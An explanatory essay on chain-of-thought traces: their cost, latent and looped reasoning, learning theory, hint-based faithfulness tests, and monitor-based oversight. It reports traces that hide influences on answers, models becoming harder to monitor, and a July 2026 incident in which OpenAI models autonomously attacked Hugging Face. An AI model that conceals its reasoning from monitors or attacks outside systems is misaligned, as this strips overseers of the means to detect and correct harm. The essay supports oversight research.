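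Developers introduced traces to make models more capable, not to make them easier to inspect. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it has to produce its next word, as Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* If it writes down an intermediate result, such as 270, it can read that number back and only has to halve it. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* that results from mid-2023 made him confident that the company could scale up the training of models that reason this way. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, credit traces with significant advances in what language models can do.

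Readable reasoning was a by-product of developers' efforts to improve model performance. A developer that finds a faster way for its models to store intermediate results has a commercial reason to stop making them write the results out.

A trace also differs from the object list in a strictly modular car, where the planner receives only the list. A language model receives the question x as well as the trace r when it writes its answer a, so a = g(x, r). If it can compute 135 directly from the question, the trace may play no part. To test this, an auditor could change 270 to 290 in the trace and let the model continue. If the answer becomes 145, the model used that line. If it stays at 135, the model either didn't need the line or corrected the mistake.

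### What a long trace costs

A model writes one token at a time, and each token needs a pass through the network that can't start until the previous token is finished. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second at a cost of $10 per million. A 10,000-token reasoning trace takes 100 seconds and costs 10 cents, while a 200-token answer takes 2 seconds and costs a fifth of a cent. For a billion such questions, the traces would cost $100 million. If the model were driving a car at 25 mph, even a 20-token trace would take 0.2 seconds, during which the car would travel more than 2 meters.

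Latent reasoning keeps the intermediate steps as numbers inside the network. One method feeds the network's final list of numbers back in as the next input without first turning it into a token. A list of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, while a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 17, so writing the steps as text may discard a lot of information that the model could have used.

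Another method, called recurrent depth, runs some of the network's layers several times before the model writes each token. Models built this way are called looped transformers. The repeated layers use the same parameters, so the model can do more calculation without needing memory for a larger network. If a share s of the network runs k times, and the trace shrinks from T tokens to T′, the cost relative to an ordinary model is

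(T′ / T) × (1 + s(k − 1)).

If half the network runs three times, each token costs twice as much. Shortening the trace from 10,000 tokens to 2,000 would still cut the total to 40% of the ordinary model's, or 4 cents and about 40 seconds. Shortening the trace only to 6,000 tokens would make the looped model 20% more expensive than the ordinary one.

The saving in this example comes from the model not writing 8,000 tokens that someone could have read. Some may have been padding, but others may have recorded steps the model now does internally.

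### Learning from steps and from answers

Traces can also make a task easier to learn. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified model that applies one fixed rule T times, adding a symbol to the text each time. The last symbol is the answer. A learner that doesn't know the rule receives examples with either the full trace or only the answer, then has to predict the answers to new prompts.

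*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, by Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), gives a construction that helps explain why traces can be so useful. A hidden sequence starts with T zeros and continues with T unknown bits. A prompt is a run of k zeros, and the rule repeatedly adds the next bit of the sequence. After T steps, the answer is the kth unknown bit, and the trace also contains all the unknown bits before it.

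Suppose T is 1,000 and every k from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely. An answer reveals one bit, which the learner may already know, so learning 95% of the bits takes about 3,000 answers. With full traces, 19 examples are enough on average. If T is 10,000, the learner needs about 30,000 answers but still only 19 traces.

Joshi and colleagues proved that the number of answers needed grows at most in proportion to T, and that for some families of rules it does grow that fast. They also showed that the number of traces needed grows no faster than the logarithm of T. Hanneke and colleagues then proved that the number of traces doesn't have to grow with T at all if the family of rules has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns the rules can produce. When the learner sees only answers, the number needed can grow at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending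 on the rules.

But these theorems are about the number of examples, and each trace contains many labels. Nineteen traces of 1,000 steps contain 19,000 labeled steps, more than six times the 3,000 answers. If people had to label every step by hand, the traces could cost more than the answers. Rajaraman and colleagues show that a learner can sometimes need fewer labels by choosing which steps to have labeled. For calculations in which each step depends only on the current state and the next input, such as keeping a running total, the number of labels needed grows more slowly than any power of T. A developer paying lawyers to check a model's reasoning could save money with such a method, if it worked on legal reasoning.

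Traces can also save computing. Joshi and colleagues study rules that compare a weighted sum of recent bits with a cutoff. A learner can find such a rule efficiently from traces, but no learner can do so from answers alone, assuming that certain problems related to cryptography are hard.

In other cases, the whole task is easier to learn than its steps. Joshi and colleagues construct a family of rules that first write an arbitrary bit for each of D prompts and then always write 0. A learner needs no examples to predict the final answer, but it can't reliably learn the first step from fewer than D/2 examples. Similarly, a car that should stop for any large object in its lane doesn't need to distinguish a sofa from a mattress. Labels for that distinction would cost money without improving the braking.

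Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which weakens the results. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) shows that, for some families of rules, the number of traces needed can then grow in proportion to the length of the traces. Traces still help a great deal in one natural family, where each token depends on the previous d tokens. If the traces are d² tokens long, learning from answers alone takes roughly d times as many examples as learning from traces.

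Like the 2016 theorem on testing driving systems in parts, these results show how valuable information about intermediate steps can be. But they concern learning and don't show that a trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. They assume that the steps in the trace produced the answer, and an auditor of a real model would want to find out whether that is true.

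### Do traces show what influenced the answer?

A common test of faithfulness uses a planted hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version in which a model first answers a multiple-choice question. Researchers then repeat the question, adding that a Stanford professor favors a different answer. If the model switches to the professor's answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers can check whether the trace mentions the hint.

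*Lie to Me* (2026) reports a hint experiment on 12 reasoning models. In the 10,276 cases where a hint influenced the answer, the traces acknowledged it 69.7% of the time, according to a Sonnet model that judged them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was higher for newer models in two families:

| Family | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
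| DeepSeek | R1: 74.8% | V3.2-Speciale: 89.9% |
| Qwen | QwQ-32B: 56.3% | Qwen3.5-27B: 68.3% |

An average of 82.6% of traces acknowledged the hint under a second judging method. About 17% therefore didn't, compared with about 30% under the first method, so small differences between models shouldn't count for much.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to look for reasons to choose C. If the trace gives those reasons and the model chooses C because of them, the trace describes part of the cause. A model may also mention the hint while checking its answer even if the hint had no influence, so a mention doesn't show that the hint affected the answer. The experiments used three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about frontier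 models, but the objection applies to how any hint experiment should be interpreted.

A trace can leave out some influences and still help people catch misbehavior. OpenAI researchers measured this in *Monitoring Monitorability*, using GPT-5 Thinking as a monitor to read other models' traces. Their score multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 95% scores about 0.86, while one that flags everything scores 0. Reading traces worked better than looking at actions alone, and the frontier models they tested were generally but not perfectly monitorable.

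Researchers also found that longer traces are usually easier to monitor. A developer that shortens traces to save money may therefore make its model harder to monitor, whether by using latent reasoning or by training the model to write less.

Traces have already helped investigators. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that reading the models' traces was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). The traces served much like the Uber car's log after the Tempe crash, although the log's object list has a more precise meaning than a model's account of its reasoning.

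### Doing more without a trace

The better a model predicts text, the less it seems to need a trace. The usual measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the average error per token, so lower is better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower perplexity after their initial training can do more reasoning without a trace. Some architecture changes have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity.

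If a model can solve a problem without writing anything down, an auditor learns less from any trace it does write about what it needed to calculate. This could happen even if no developer adopted latent reasoning. Some training pressures can also make traces less informative. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent, though it calls its two measures imperfect.

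GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, fits this trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as quoted in Davies and Bearman's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability and says the model can complete many more tasks without any trace. According to The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, a technique that improved Astra's performance also makes it reveal less of its reasoning. Kahn identifies the technique as recurrent depth and reports that it can make models considerably cheaper to run, while many businesses are complaining about prices.

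OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited its use of looping so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible. Pachocki said monitoring could become harder for reasons other than such changes in architecture. The findings on perplexity support him, but OpenAI's research also found that some architectural changes make models better at reasoning without a written trace. The public evidence doesn't show how much of Astra's decline came from each cause. Davies and Bearman write that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed the reported architecture.

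Training can also make traces more monitorable. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a model for writing traces that are informative about its output. It improved monitorability in all three models they tested, whose traces had become less monitorable. The method needs no labels, so it avoids the main expense of training a readable stage in a car. But a trace can predict an answer without explaining it. A doctor who reads "The dose is 135 mg" in a trace learns what the model will recommend, but nothing about the child's kidneys.

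### Who has promised to keep traces readable?

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped write *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025). Pachocki was a co-author, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* called readable traces a fragile opportunity for safety and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect the traces. A developer could follow this recommendation and still choose a cheaper model.

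OpenAI has made the most explicit public statements. Pachocki wrote that "we care deeply" about monitoring traces and that strengthening this monitoring is a core goal of the company's current research. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) publicly released many of the company's tests in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. These steps are useful but don't commit OpenAI to a minimum level of monitorability, and the company released Astra after measuring a decline in it.

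Other developers report similar problems. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as saying that Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, although its traces remain legible and informative. They add that Anthropic has raised concerns, particularly about its most powerful models, the Mythos class.

As of October 2026, Davies and Bearman knew of no frontier model that was confirmed to use latent reasoning in place of text. Latent reasoning has worked in research models, and they expect that removing the need for words could make models significantly more efficient and capable. In the example with 10,000-token traces, a company that kept the traces would pay 2.5 times as much for reasoning as a rival with the looped model. It might accept that cost if it knew its rivals would keep theirs too. Several safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra's own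 traces than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish five measures, including how easy traces are to read, how faithful they are, and how much harmful behavior a monitor misses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have together reported all five, but none of the companies has reported them all. Publishing the measures would let each company see whether its rivals were keeping their traces readable. Publication alone might not be enough, because OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline, received considerable criticism, and released the model anyway.

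Outsiders would also need to see the traces to check the figures. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI gave customers only summaries and a count of the tokens in the trace. Anthropic could return the full text or a summary, but its Fable and Mythos models left the trace out by default. Companies have reasons to hide traces, since competitors could train models on them and some contain dangerous information. Davies and Bearman therefore want qualified outside evaluators to have access to the full traces and architectural details. Without that access, outsiders have to rely on what developers say about their traces, as with Waymo's account of the Santa Monica collision.
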